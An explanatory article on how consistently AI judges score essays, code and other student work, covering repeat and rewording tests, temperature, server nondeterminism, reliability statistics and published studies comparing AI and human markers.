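# Consistency of AI feedback on human work and its effect on learners

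## What it means for feedback to be consistent

AI feedback is the score, comments, or both that a language model returns when a learner submits work such as an essay, a program or a portfolio. The model, called an AI judge in this role, may run inside a marking product or an ordinary chatbot. Its feedback is consistent when the same work gets the same result. Researchers have studied this property in human markers for more than a century.

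Suppose a student pastes a history essay into a chatbot and asks for a mark out of 100 and advice on how to improve. The chatbot gives it 68 and advises the student to sharpen the thesis, cite more primary sources and shorten the conclusion. The student then sends the unchanged essay in a new chat. This time the chatbot gives it 61 and advises the student to define the key terms, answer a counterargument and expand the conclusion. The two replies contradict each other about the conclusion. If a revised draft later scores 65, the student can't tell from the mark whether the essay got better or worse.

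Many students could run into this. *GenAI vs teachers* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) reports that half of the 6,960 students in an Australian survey had sought feedback from generative AI. According to Open Forum's *How students use – and abuse – AI*, 84% of those users found it helpful, about the same share as for their lecturers' feedback, though they trusted their teachers considerably more. In the UK, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that the share of undergraduates using generative AI for assessments had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put it at 94%. These UK figures do not measure how many students seek feedback on drafts, so the Australian figure is the better guide to that.

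### What can change between two submissions

In the example, the essay, the request and the model stayed the same between runs, but the score changed by seven marks. Repeat consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same result under those conditions.

The wording of a request can also change, as when a student types "grade this" instead of "mark this". Rewording consistency is the degree to which the score stays the same, as it should, when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A student who adds a rubric (a written list of criteria with a description of each level of performance), or asks for the standards of a final-year examiner, has changed the substance of the instructions and should expect a different answer.

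The model may also change without the student's knowledge, because providers update models under the same product name and withdraw old versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited twelve AI judges on 2,377 essays and found that scores shifted in all five version changes studied. One provider withdrew access to a judge partway through the audit. Finally, a student may take the essay to another company's model, which may be consistently harsher or more lenient, a tendency called the judge's severity.

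Fixing one kind of inconsistency can leave others in place. Averaging ten scores from the same model reduces the differences between runs, but it doesn't correct a model that marks every essay ten points too low or prevent an update from changing the scores.

### How a model produces a score and a comment

A language model takes in all the text so far (the instructions, any rubric and the essay) as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. The essay's score consists of one or more tokens picked this way.

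Temperature (T) controls how the software picks each token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives a mark of 60 a probability of 0.5, 65 a probability of 0.3 and 55 a probability of 0.2 at temperature 1, two submissions of the same essay will receive the same mark only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). At temperature 0.7, the probabilities become about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, and the two marks match about 43% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so every submission of the essay gets 60.

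The model generates the comment by the same process, over hundreds of tokens, and each token it picks affects the ones after it. If one run opens with "Your thesis" and another with "Your evidence", the two comments may end up with little in common. If the model writes the score first, it writes the comment with that score already in the text, so the comment doesn't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at the score.

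In Sunkavalli's audit, sampling at temperature 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature therefore makes repeated runs much more consistent, though usually not identical, because small differences in how servers round and batch the arithmetic can still change the mark when two marks are almost equally likely. Moving from 0.7 to 0 changed the judges' average scores by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, so harsh judges remained harsh. Temperature 0 also hides the model's uncertainty. The student in the example above would keep getting 60 and never learn that the model had put half its probability on other marks. Students who use ordinary chat applications usually cannot change the setting.

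### Consistent, accurate and learnable

A judge that gives every essay 60 is perfectly consistent and would pass any test that resubmits or rewords an essay, but it is useless because the best and worst writers in the class get the same mark. Real judges also tend to bunch their marks together. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. All three pulled marks towards about 60. Where human markers had put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them about 3 apart. This tendency to overrate weak work and underrate strong work is called compression.

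Accuracy is how close a score comes to the reference, usually the marks of trained human markers. A judge can be accurate on average and still be inconsistent. For example, a judge might score the same essay 52, 68, 57 and 63 when the reference is 60. The mean is 60, so a university that only wanted the average of a large cohort could use this judge. But a student sees one score at a time. If the first submission gets 52 and the second gets 68, a student who made a trivial edit in between will think the edit gained 16 marks.

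Averaging scores over repeated runs helps when a judge's scores vary, but it doesn't correct a judge that is steadily wrong. Sunkavalli describes dependability, a measure of how reproducible a judge's scores are over repeated runs, as "consistency, not correctness". A builder who reruns the model until the average settles learns which mark the model tends to give, which may be some way from the right one.

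A judge could be consistent and accurate and still teach very little. For example, its mark might depend on a weighted mixture of forty features of the text. It gives the same essay the same mark every time and agrees with the examiners, but its comment is always some version of "strengthen your analysis". The student revises and may get a higher mark, but learns nothing that carries over to the next essay. The student needs a learnable criterion, one they can learn to apply to new work and so predict the judge's verdict.

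A criterion that is easy to learn is useful only if it is worth learning, though. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company No More Marking runs AI judges for schools, consider an AI that simply measures essay length. Its judgements would be highly reproducible but would miss most of what makes writing good. Because its rule would be very easy to learn, pupils would write longer essays and teachers would end up teaching them to.

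Human markers can be just as hard to learn from. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), an article from SEDA, a British association for university teaching staff, describes a department where some markers' marks followed their ratings of the academic content, while others' followed generic matters such as writing and referencing. The second group tended to mark higher, and the external examiners noticed none of this. A student there could have learned one marker's preferences and still been wrong about the next marker's.

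### Four statistics

Most evidence on AI judges is reported as one of four numbers. An invented example shows how three of them work. A judge scores three essays twice, first in a class of mixed ability and then in a class where everyone writes at about the same level.

| Essay | Mixed class, run 1 | Mixed class, run 2 | Even class, run 1 | Even class, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
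| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 66 | 65 | 61 |

The exact repeat rate is the share of works that get an identical score the second time. Here it is one in three in both classes. It is easy to explain but crude, because a change from 60 to 61 counts as much as a change from 60 to 80. It also depends on the scale, because a judge that often fails to repeat the exact percentage may still give the same degree class nearly every time.

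The standard deviation of repeated scores measures how far the scores for one piece of work typically differ from their average. In each class, the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the two scores is 8 for essay A, 0 for B and 8 for C. The average variance is 5.3, and its square root is 2.3 marks. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the judge's scores will fall within 2.3 marks of the essay's long-run average. Students can use this figure most directly. In their 2005 review of research on marking reliability, Meadows and Billington cite the psychometrician Lee Cronbach's view that a closely related figure, the standard error of measurement, is the most important single thing to report about a test.

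The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares this run-to-run spread with the real spread between essays. In the mixed class the essays' averages are 52, 60 and 68, with a variance of 64. About 2.7 of that is leftover noise from the runs, which leaves 61.3. Dividing 61.3 by the sum of 61.3 and 5.3 gives an ICC of 0.92. In the even class the averages are 57, 60 and 63, the same sum gives 6.3 divided by 11.7, and the ICC is only 0.54. The judge was exactly as unsteady in both classes. So a high ICC may owe as much to a varied set of essays as to a steady judge, and anyone comparing ICCs from two studies should check how varied the work was. (The parts of the spread that enter the sum are called variance components.)

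Researchers usually use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) to compare a judge with a human marker. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of two numbers: the average squared gap between the two sets of scores, and the average squared gap expected if the judge's scores were assigned to the essays at random. Suppose a human gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge that compresses the scale gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The average squared gap is 0.5 and the gap expected at random is 1.5, so QWK is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. A judge that gives all four essays a 3 gets a QWK of 0, even if it gives the same scores every time. QWK also reflects differences in severity, which an ordinary correlation does not. If the human gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 but QWK is 0.71.

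Corsi and colleagues measured both how repeatable the models' marks were and how well they agreed with human marks. They rescored 165 assignments five times at temperature 0 and found ICCs between 0.968 and 0.999, with the degree class unchanged on 87% to 99% of assignments, depending on the model. Agreement with the human marks was weaker, with QWK between 0.28 and 0.61 across models and universities. Testing the models only by resubmitting work would have missed this.

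### How consistent human markers are

Human markers often don't agree closely with one another, which makes those QWK figures look better than they otherwise would. As Meadows and Billington recount, Laming (1990) compared the marks that pairs of markers independently gave to the same university examination answers. In one year the correlations ran from 0.47 to 0.72. In the other they ran from 0.13 to 0.37, and Laming concluded that that year's marking was too imprecise to support the degree classes the students received.

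Dracup (1997) reached a more optimistic conclusion about marking in psychology degrees. First and second markers' marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and did not correlate significantly on some small optional units. Averaged over all of a student's units, however, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.93, and most students' overall results could be expected to lie within two per cent of their true scores. Agreement can be low on some units and high overall because errors on single pieces of work partly cancel over a whole degree, which doesn't help a student who gets one mark on one draft.

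Markers also disagree with themselves. White (1984) slipped two essays into a large batch at California State University and had the same readers score them again a year later on a six-point scale. Only 20% of the scores were identical. A model at temperature 0 is much more consistent when it scores the same work again. The comparison is loose, though, because White's readers scored the essays a year apart and the scales differ.

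Markers disagree in their comments as well as their marks. Read, Francis and Robson (2005), in *Gender, 'bias', assessment and feedback*, gave two sample essays to 50 historians at universities in England and Wales, who varied considerably both in the degree class they awarded and in what they praised and criticised. Read and colleagues concluded that the reader constructs an essay's quality, so nobody can establish it objectively. Bloxham and colleagues (2016), who studied 24 experienced assessors, likewise found that markers interpret the same criteria differently. Even if quality can be established objectively, accuracy is hard to measure against one person's mark, because a judge can look inaccurate when the marker was having an off day.

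This affects how to read the results of Corsi and colleagues. At Cambridge, the best model's ranking of assignments correlated with the human marks at 0.67, within their human benchmark range of 0.47 to 0.93. The best models at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan reached 0.46 and 0.43, just below that range. But the benchmark leaves out Laming's worse year. When that year is included, no university's best model falls below the range of human markers, mostly because the bottom of that range is so low.

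## Testing whether the same work gets the same score twice

Repeat consistency is the easiest property of an AI judge to test, because the test needs no human marks. The tester submits each of a set of real works several times to the same model, with the same rubric, instructions and settings, and measures how much the scores vary. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 model calls, and at that rate scoring fifty essays five times each would cost about a dollar.

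### Running the test

The works should come from the whole range of quality, because a judge that scores average essays consistently may be less consistent on very weak or very strong ones, and a random sample of a class contains few of either. Corsi and colleagues chose their 165 assignments in similar numbers from almost every degree class at each university, and took all the third-class assignments where a university had only four or five. A wide sample raises the ICC, so the tester should also report the standard deviation of repeated scores.

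Each submission needs a new session, because in the same chat the first score would be part of the model's input for the second. Caching, in which a server stores a reply and returns it for an identical request, can also make scores look more consistent than they are. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four AI judges ten times without blocking the cache, and therefore treats the results as lower bounds on instability. Adding a random string to each request would prevent caching, but the requests would no longer be strictly identical.

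The tester should also ask for the score in a fixed format and count the replies that contain no score. In a pilot, Ayyagari let Gemini 2.5 Pro write freely and give its verdict at the end. About 24% of the replies contained no usable verdict, mostly because they hit the length limit first. Requiring a structured reply with a verdict field almost eliminated these failures.

Scoring fifty works five times each will usually give a standard deviation within about 5% of its true value, and scoring them three times each within about 7%, if the judge's scores vary about equally from run to run on all the works. The exact repeat rate, the share of works that get the same mark on every run, falls as runs are added. If a judge gives an essay its usual mark nine times in ten, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time, five runs 59% and ten runs 35%. An exact repeat rate therefore means little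 without the number of runs.

For a tool that reports grades, the tester should also report the share of works that stay in the same grade band in every run. This share depends on how close the works' average scores are to a grade boundary. If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 marks, an essay that averages 65 will rarely leave the 60–69 band. An essay whose average is right on a boundary will get different bands in two runs half the time.

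### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same score

Identical requests to shared commercial servers often produce different replies, even at temperature 0, where the replies should be identical. Ayyagari cites three likely causes from earlier research but does not isolate them.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can slightly change the sum. In the usual double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A large language model does billions of such operations for every token, on chips that split the work among many parallel units.

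Batching makes the order of those operations unpredictable. A provider's server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. The rounding errors behind a student's score may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

Routing can have a larger effect. Many large models contain a router that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. On some systems the router's choice depends partly on the other requests in the batch, so the same essay may pass through different experts each time. The provider may also run the request on a different generation of chip.

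These differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens are almost equally probable. There are many more such places when a judge writes a long explanation before its score than when it writes only a number.

Ayyagari measured how much a judge's verdicts vary at temperature 0 when the tester also keeps the judge on one model version. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models each judged whether a chatbot's answer was better than, worse than or tied with a reference answer, ten times for each pair. On 5,000 pairs from the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of Gemini gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time. The figure was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on a second benchmark. Ayyagari ran all four on the same Google cloud platform and could not tell whether the differences between the models came from the models themselves or from how the platform served them.

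The instability was concentrated in a few cases. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard pairs, and on the other 12.5% two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Over hundreds of questions the errors largely cancelled, and no chatbot went from beating the reference overall to losing to it. Errors can't cancel this way when a student asks which of two drafts is better, because the student gets only one verdict, and two drafts of one essay are likely to be close in quality.

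### How large the spread is in essay scores

Sunkavalli's audit measured how much scores for the same essay varied between runs at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the scores. Twelve AI judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Brazilian students wrote the essays on eight set topics as practice for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies. Eleven of the judges also gave three scores to each of 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated scoring competition.

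Because every judge scored every essay repeatedly, Sunkavalli could split the variance of the scores by source, a method called generalizability theory. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had earlier applied it to AI scores on an American exam in Chinese. The Portuguese essays gave these components:

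| Source of the differences | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and its topic | 14,552 | Some essays score higher than others with all the judges |
| Judge | 4,048 | Some judges are harsher on everything |
| Judge by topic | 245 | Some judges are harsher on certain topics |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | A judge rates a particular essay higher or lower than the other judges do |
| Repeat run | 1,877 | The same judge scores the same essay differently |
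| Total | 24,193 | |

The square root of 1,877 is about 43, so repeated scores for one essay have a standard deviation of about 43 points in 1,000. That is roughly one 40-point step on one of the five competencies. The gap between two runs varies more than a single run does, by a factor of √2, which gives 61 points. A student who resubmits an unchanged essay will therefore see the score rise by 61 points or more about one time in six, and fall by as much about equally often. With a pass mark of 600, an essay whose long-run average is 620 would fail on roughly a third of its submissions. (These figures assume bell-shaped errors, which is only approximately true of scores that move in steps of 40.)

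Dependability is the share of the variance that would reappear if the scoring were repeated. For a tool that always uses the same judge, everything that stays the same between runs counts towards it, including the judge's peculiar opinions about topics and essays. The judge's overall harshness is left out because it shifts every score by the same amount and so adds no variance. The stable part is 14,552 + 245 + 3,471 = 18,268. Variance between runs adds 1,877, for a total of 20,145, so dependability is 18,268 / 20,145 = 0.91. Sunkavalli's own formula is stricter and counts only the differences between essays on the same topic as signal, which gives about 0.88.

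Dependability drops to 0.60 (14,552 divided by 24,193) if the judge is drawn at random from the twelve, as when a student uses whichever chatbot is available, because only the differences that all the judges share reappear reliably. The repeat test detects only the variance of 1,877 and misses the 7,764 that comes from the choice of judge, which is about four times as large.

These are averages across judges, and the noisiest judge had about six times the run-to-run variance of the steadiest. By Sunkavalli's formula, nine of the twelve judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. The essay component also depends on Sunkavalli's sample of essays, which was stratified by human score and covered only eight topics.

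### Why published results disagree

Other repeat tests seem to contradict one another. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) found weak repeat consistency in five models that marked essays from an Italian master's course in psychology. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found a fairly high intraclass correlation (ICC) on handwritten exam answers, but about half or more of the marks changed between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared pairs of chatbot answers and found that two OpenAI models differed from their own majority verdict about one time in seven.

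| Study | Works and scale | Temperature and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | 165 assignments, 0–100 | 0, five runs | ICC 0.968–0.999; same degree class in every run for 86.7–99.4% |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | 67 essays, 0–30 | 0.25, three runs | Kendall's W 0.00–0.42 |
| Tonmoy and colleagues | 291 exam criteria, worth 0.5–4 marks each | 0.7, five runs | ICC 0.79–0.87; same mark in every run for 36–50% |
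| Ayyagari | 13,050 pairs of answers: better, worse or tie | 0, ten runs | Two runs disagree 0.13–9.7% of the time |
| Yagubyan | 29 pairs of answers: better, worse or tie | 1, fifty runs; 0, ten runs | 13.6% minority verdicts at 1; 2.8% and 7.9% at 0 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Kendall's W measures how closely several runs agree on the order of the essays, and 1 means the same order every time. Three runs that ordered the essays at random would give a W of about 0.33 on average, so values near 0 are a sign of tied scores, which lower W. In the Italian study, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 were perfectly consistent on pertinence, giving every essay the full 6 marks in all three runs, but their W was 0.00.

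The total marks in that study had a similar problem. Claude 3.5's totals averaged 29.1 out of 30, and one mark separated the bottom quarter of the essays from the top quarter. Its W for the totals was 0.42, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.13 between runs. Its average error against the human marks stayed between 2.90 and 3.00 in all three runs. Gaggioli and colleagues call the same models highly consistent in their introduction and weakly reliable in their abstract. Both descriptions fit, because the scores stayed near 29 but the ranking of the essays was close to random. A student would get nearly the same mark each time and learn almost nothing from it about how the essay compared with others.

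The ICC can also make a model look steadier than it is. The steadiest of Tonmoy and colleagues' models had an ICC of 0.87 and an average standard deviation of 0.25 marks, but it gave the same mark in all five runs on only 49.8% of the criteria. Part of that ICC comes from the exams themselves, whose criteria were worth anywhere from half a mark to four marks. Even a judge that gave every criterion two-thirds of the available marks would produce widely spread scores, and the ICC would count that spread as real differences between works. The model that agreed best with the examiner had the lowest ICC, 0.79, so a builder who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the least steady of the three.

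The marking scale also affects consistency. In a study at Cambridge and Nottingham, Corsi and colleagues let models choose from only 17 marks between 0 and 100. A model is more likely to repeat a mark on a coarse scale, but any change is larger. GPT-5.4's marks had a standard deviation of only 0.73, yet 13% of assignments changed degree class at least once in five runs. For Gemini 3 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.01 and under 1% of assignments changed class.

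Yagubyan and Ayyagari define flip rate differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Suppose a judge prefers one answer in eight runs out of ten and the other answer in two. Yagubyan counts the minority verdicts and gets a flip rate of 20%. Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which is 16 of 45, or 36%. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were almost equally good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flips may come from the order and not from repetition alone.

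Temperature explains part of the rest. When Yagubyan reran the same pairs at temperature 0, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Model age may be another explanation, since Gaggioli and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 while Corsi and colleagues used models available in March 2026, but newer models are not always more consistent. In Ayyagari's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdicts less often than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard (3.6% against 5.2%). On a benchmark where the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, the higher-scoring answer in a pair changed between runs more often with Sonnet 4.6 (14.7% against 12.2%).

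### Averaging repeated scores

If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging k runs divides the run-to-run variance by k. The table applies this to Sunkavalli's components. The third column gives the smallest gain between two drafts that would be unlikely if the revision had made no difference. Run-to-run noise alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

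| Runs averaged per draft | Standard deviation | Smallest gain that stands out from noise | Dependability, same judge | Dependability, random judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 120 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 25 | 69 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 14 | 38 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

With one run per draft, a student would need a gain of 120 points out of 1,000 before concluding that a revision had helped. Running each draft three times lowers this to 69, which is worth the four extra submissions. Averaging helps much less when the judge is drawn at random, because ten runs of one judge still reflect that judge's severity and particular biases.

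When the judge returns a verdict instead of a number, the tester can repeat the test and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan simulated this and found that one run matched the majority of fifty runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised the figure to about 90%, and reaching 95% took eleven. Repetition was least effective on the questions where the verdicts varied most, which are the ones where a tester would most want it. On those questions, reaching 90% took fifteen runs, and fifty were not enough for 95%.

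Averaging more runs does not correct a score that is wrong on average. A judge's average squared error has three parts: the square of its overall offset from the reference, its persistent disagreement with the reference about particular essays, and the run-to-run variance. Averaging reduces only the last. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 189 points below the human reference on average. With three runs averaged, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 243 points. If this judge is about as noisy as the average judge in the audit, its typical error would be about 246 points with a single run and 242 with infinitely many. The average of ten runs would look precise, varying by only about 14 points, but it would still be 189 points too low on average.

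Human reference scores contain errors too, so Sunkavalli also compared the judges with trained raters on the English essays, which two raters had marked independently. The benchmark was the typical gap between the two raters' scores. The best judge did better than this benchmark on one of the four sets of essays and worse on the other three.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an extreme case of models that scored consistently but disagreed with human raters. Two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 chatbot answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen on 92.3%. But their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and LLaMA scored the answers 23 points higher than the humans on average. The human raters correlated 0.97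 with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' low correlations. Because LLaMA's scores rarely varied, averaging the three would have changed almost nothing.

### Sending unstable scores to a human

Repeated runs can also show which work needs a human marker. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, built a procedure for this called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation). Three small OpenAI models marked the work of 46 students on five assignments, with a total of 130 open questions and coding exercises. Each model marked every answer 20 times. The procedure used the most common mark as the provisional mark and the agreement among the 20 runs as a measure of certainty. Korthals and colleagues then simulated human review by replacing the low-certainty marks with marks from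 four human graders.

If 19 of 20 runs gave an answer 3 points, the 3 would stand, but if only 11 did, a person would mark it. Korthals and colleagues report higher accuracy with less work for the markers. The reduction in work depends on the instability being concentrated in a small share of verdicts, as it was in Ayyagari's tests, where one verdict in eight changed between runs and the rest never did. The procedure needs 20 calls for every answer, which is affordable with small models but could become expensive with larger ones.

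This kind of flagging catches only errors that change from run to run. If a tester had used it on Tiwari's LLaMA judge and sent every answer with any disagreement to a human, the human would have seen about 8 of the 300 answers. The rest would have kept marks that were typically about 28 points off the human average. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) treats repeated runs as only one kind of evidence, along with results across different models, scoring thresholds and failure cases.

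*CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) describes a system that flags doubtful marks without repeated runs, using the probability that the model assigns to its own mark. These probabilities are often too high, so the system rescales them against answers that already have trusted marks, until marks given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It keeps the confident marks, sends the rest to a human and trains the model further on the human's corrections. Comparison with trusted marks can expose a model that is confidently wrong, which agreement between runs cannot. The system needs those marks and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Asking the model how sure it is may not be an adequate substitute. Corsi and colleagues collected a confidence rating with every mark but left the ratings out of their analysis because they were uninformative.

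## Testing whether rewording changes the judgment

Students usually revise an essay before resubmitting it, by fixing spelling, rephrasing a sentence or adding an argument, and then check whether the mark changed. To find out whether it changes for good reasons, a tester edits the work and compares the scores before and after. The invariance test uses edits that should not affect the score, such as synonyms, a new layout, a simpler reading level, or typos where the rubric ignores spelling. The directional test uses edits that should lower the score, such as removing an argument or planting a bug in code.

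A judge has to pass both invariance and directional tests, because one that gives every essay 60 would pass any invariance test, and one that lowers its score after any edit would pass any directional test that expects a lower score.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, ran both tests on AI reviews of research papers. For the directional test they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score changes by size and checks whether the falls outweigh the rises by more than chance would allow. For the invariance test they used a pair of one-sided tests (TOST). The tester sets a margin, the largest average change that would be harmless, and checks that the true change is reliably smaller than that in both directions. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because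 it can miss a large effect when the sample is small. Li and colleagues set the margin at one point on a ten-point scale, so an edit that lowered every paper's score by 0.8 points could have passed as harmless.

### Building and checking the edits

Suppose a history essay contains this paragraph:

Bread prices in Paris rose sharply in the spring of 1789. A labourer's family already spent about half its income on bread, so the rise left little for anything else. Hunger therefore helped bring crowds into the streets that summer.

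And suppose a programming student submits this function:

```python
def mean(marks):
    total = 0
    for m in marks:
        total += m
    return total / len(marks)
```

| Edit | Paragraph | Function | Score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other words | "climbed steeply" for "rose sharply" | rename `marks` to `values` | stay |
| Layout | add a line break | add a blank line | stay |
| Simpler form | split the second sentence in two | replace the loop with `sum(marks)` | stay |
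| Typo | "sharpley" | misspell a word in a comment | stay |
| Flaw | delete the second sentence | divide by `len(marks) - 1` | fall |

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the rubric. Renaming `marks` to `x` is harmless if the rubric covers only whether the function works, but not if it also covers how readable the names are.

The tester can easily check the function by running it. `mean([4, 6])` returns 5 before and after the renaming, and 10 with the planted bug. For the paragraph, someone who doesn't know which version is the original should list the claims in each and the reasons that support them. An edit belongs in the invariance test only if the lists match. "Hunger therefore drove crowds into the streets" looks like a rewording of the last sentence, but it turns one cause among several into the main cause. The reader should also notice that the deletion leaves nothing connecting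 bread prices to hunger.

Testers can adapt other planted errors from the list in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). They can change a figure in the introduction so that it contradicts the results, strengthen "performs comparably" to "consistently surpasses", or reverse the direction of a trend.

Even careful checks can leave some doubt about whether an edit damaged a paper's soundness. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a language model to plant flaws in papers and asked three researchers to check a sample. The researchers judged that 90% of the edits did damage soundness, but they agreed only weakly about which ones. For instance, some saw inserting the word "significant" as a false statistical claim, while others saw it as loose wording.

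Automatic similarity measures can't replace this reading. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a more hesitant style. Phrases such as "may suggest" rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words, but the similarity score between the original and rewritten texts was still 0.998 out of 1. A stricter measure of factual consistency gave 0.895, the lowest score among their four rewrites.

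A deletion also makes the work shorter, which could change the score by itself. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) controls for this in its test of whether admitting limitations lowers a paper's score. It compares a copy with the statements of limitations deleted to a copy with the same length of background text deleted. The difference was only about one percentile point. For the bread paragraph, the control would be to delete a sentence of similar length that supports nothing.

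Testing on unpublished work helps because a judge that recognises a work may score it by reputation. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 submissions to a recent machine-learning conference from their titles alone.

### Subtracting the run-to-run noise

Some of the difference in score between an original and its edited copy is noise, because a judge may score the same text differently each time. Suppose a judge's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 3 marks. Each score then has a variance of 9, and the difference between two scores has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18 even if the edit has no effect. If the tester scores 40 essays once before and once after the edit and the differences have a variance of 25, the edit accounts for 25 − 18 = 7. The edit therefore typically changes an essay's score by √7, or about 2.6 marks. Without subtracting the noise, the tester would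 have reported 5 marks.

With 40 essays, the estimate of 7 is uncertain by about 6 in either direction. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the noise variance in the gap from 18 to 3.6 and the uncertainty in the estimate to about 2.4, so the extra runs are worthwhile.

This sum measures how far individual essays' scores move. The tester should also take the plain average of the gaps, which shows whether the edit pushes scores in one direction. If an edit raises half the essays by three marks and lowers the other half by three, the average is zero even though every score changed. At temperature 0 there is almost no repeat noise to subtract, but an edit can still change the model's mark to another that was nearly as probable. Such a shift affects the student's mark but need not mean that the model favours one wording.

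Leaving out this subtraction can produce a false finding. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that generates edits of this kind and lets a person accept, change or reject each one. The researchers tried it on four AI judges with four sets of texts, including school essays scored from 1 to 6, and concluded that formatting changes hurt reliability more than paraphrasing. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased copies and to between 35% and 52.5% of the copies with altered spacing. But they gave it to only 37.5% of the unaltered copies, so the essay results are no evidence that formatting changes hurt reliability. The sample was also small. Each test used ten essays, so a single essay moved a judge's rate by ten points.

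### Edits that should not matter

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) is the most thorough test on student work. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, which runs the assessment they studied. The assessment describes a situation, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and asks students how they would respond. The rubric rewards skills such as collaboration and ignores writing quality. A language model picks out relevant features of each response, and a conventional regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan took 545 responses from 318 students, spread evenly over the score range, and rescored them after each edit.

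| Edit | Average score (original 3.11) |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Paste the whole response in twice | 2.82 |
| Garble 10% of the characters | 3.21 |
| Garble 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
| Garble 50% of the characters | 1.70 |
| Rewrite at a US third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
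| Rewrite at a first-year university level | 3.22 |
| Move to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Move to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

The system did well on both tests. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer but did not raise their scores, and pasting the response in twice lowered the score. An older scoring system without a large language model had given duplicated responses almost a full point more on a six-point scale. Typos hardly affected the score until the text was close to unreadable, and off-topic answers scored much lower.

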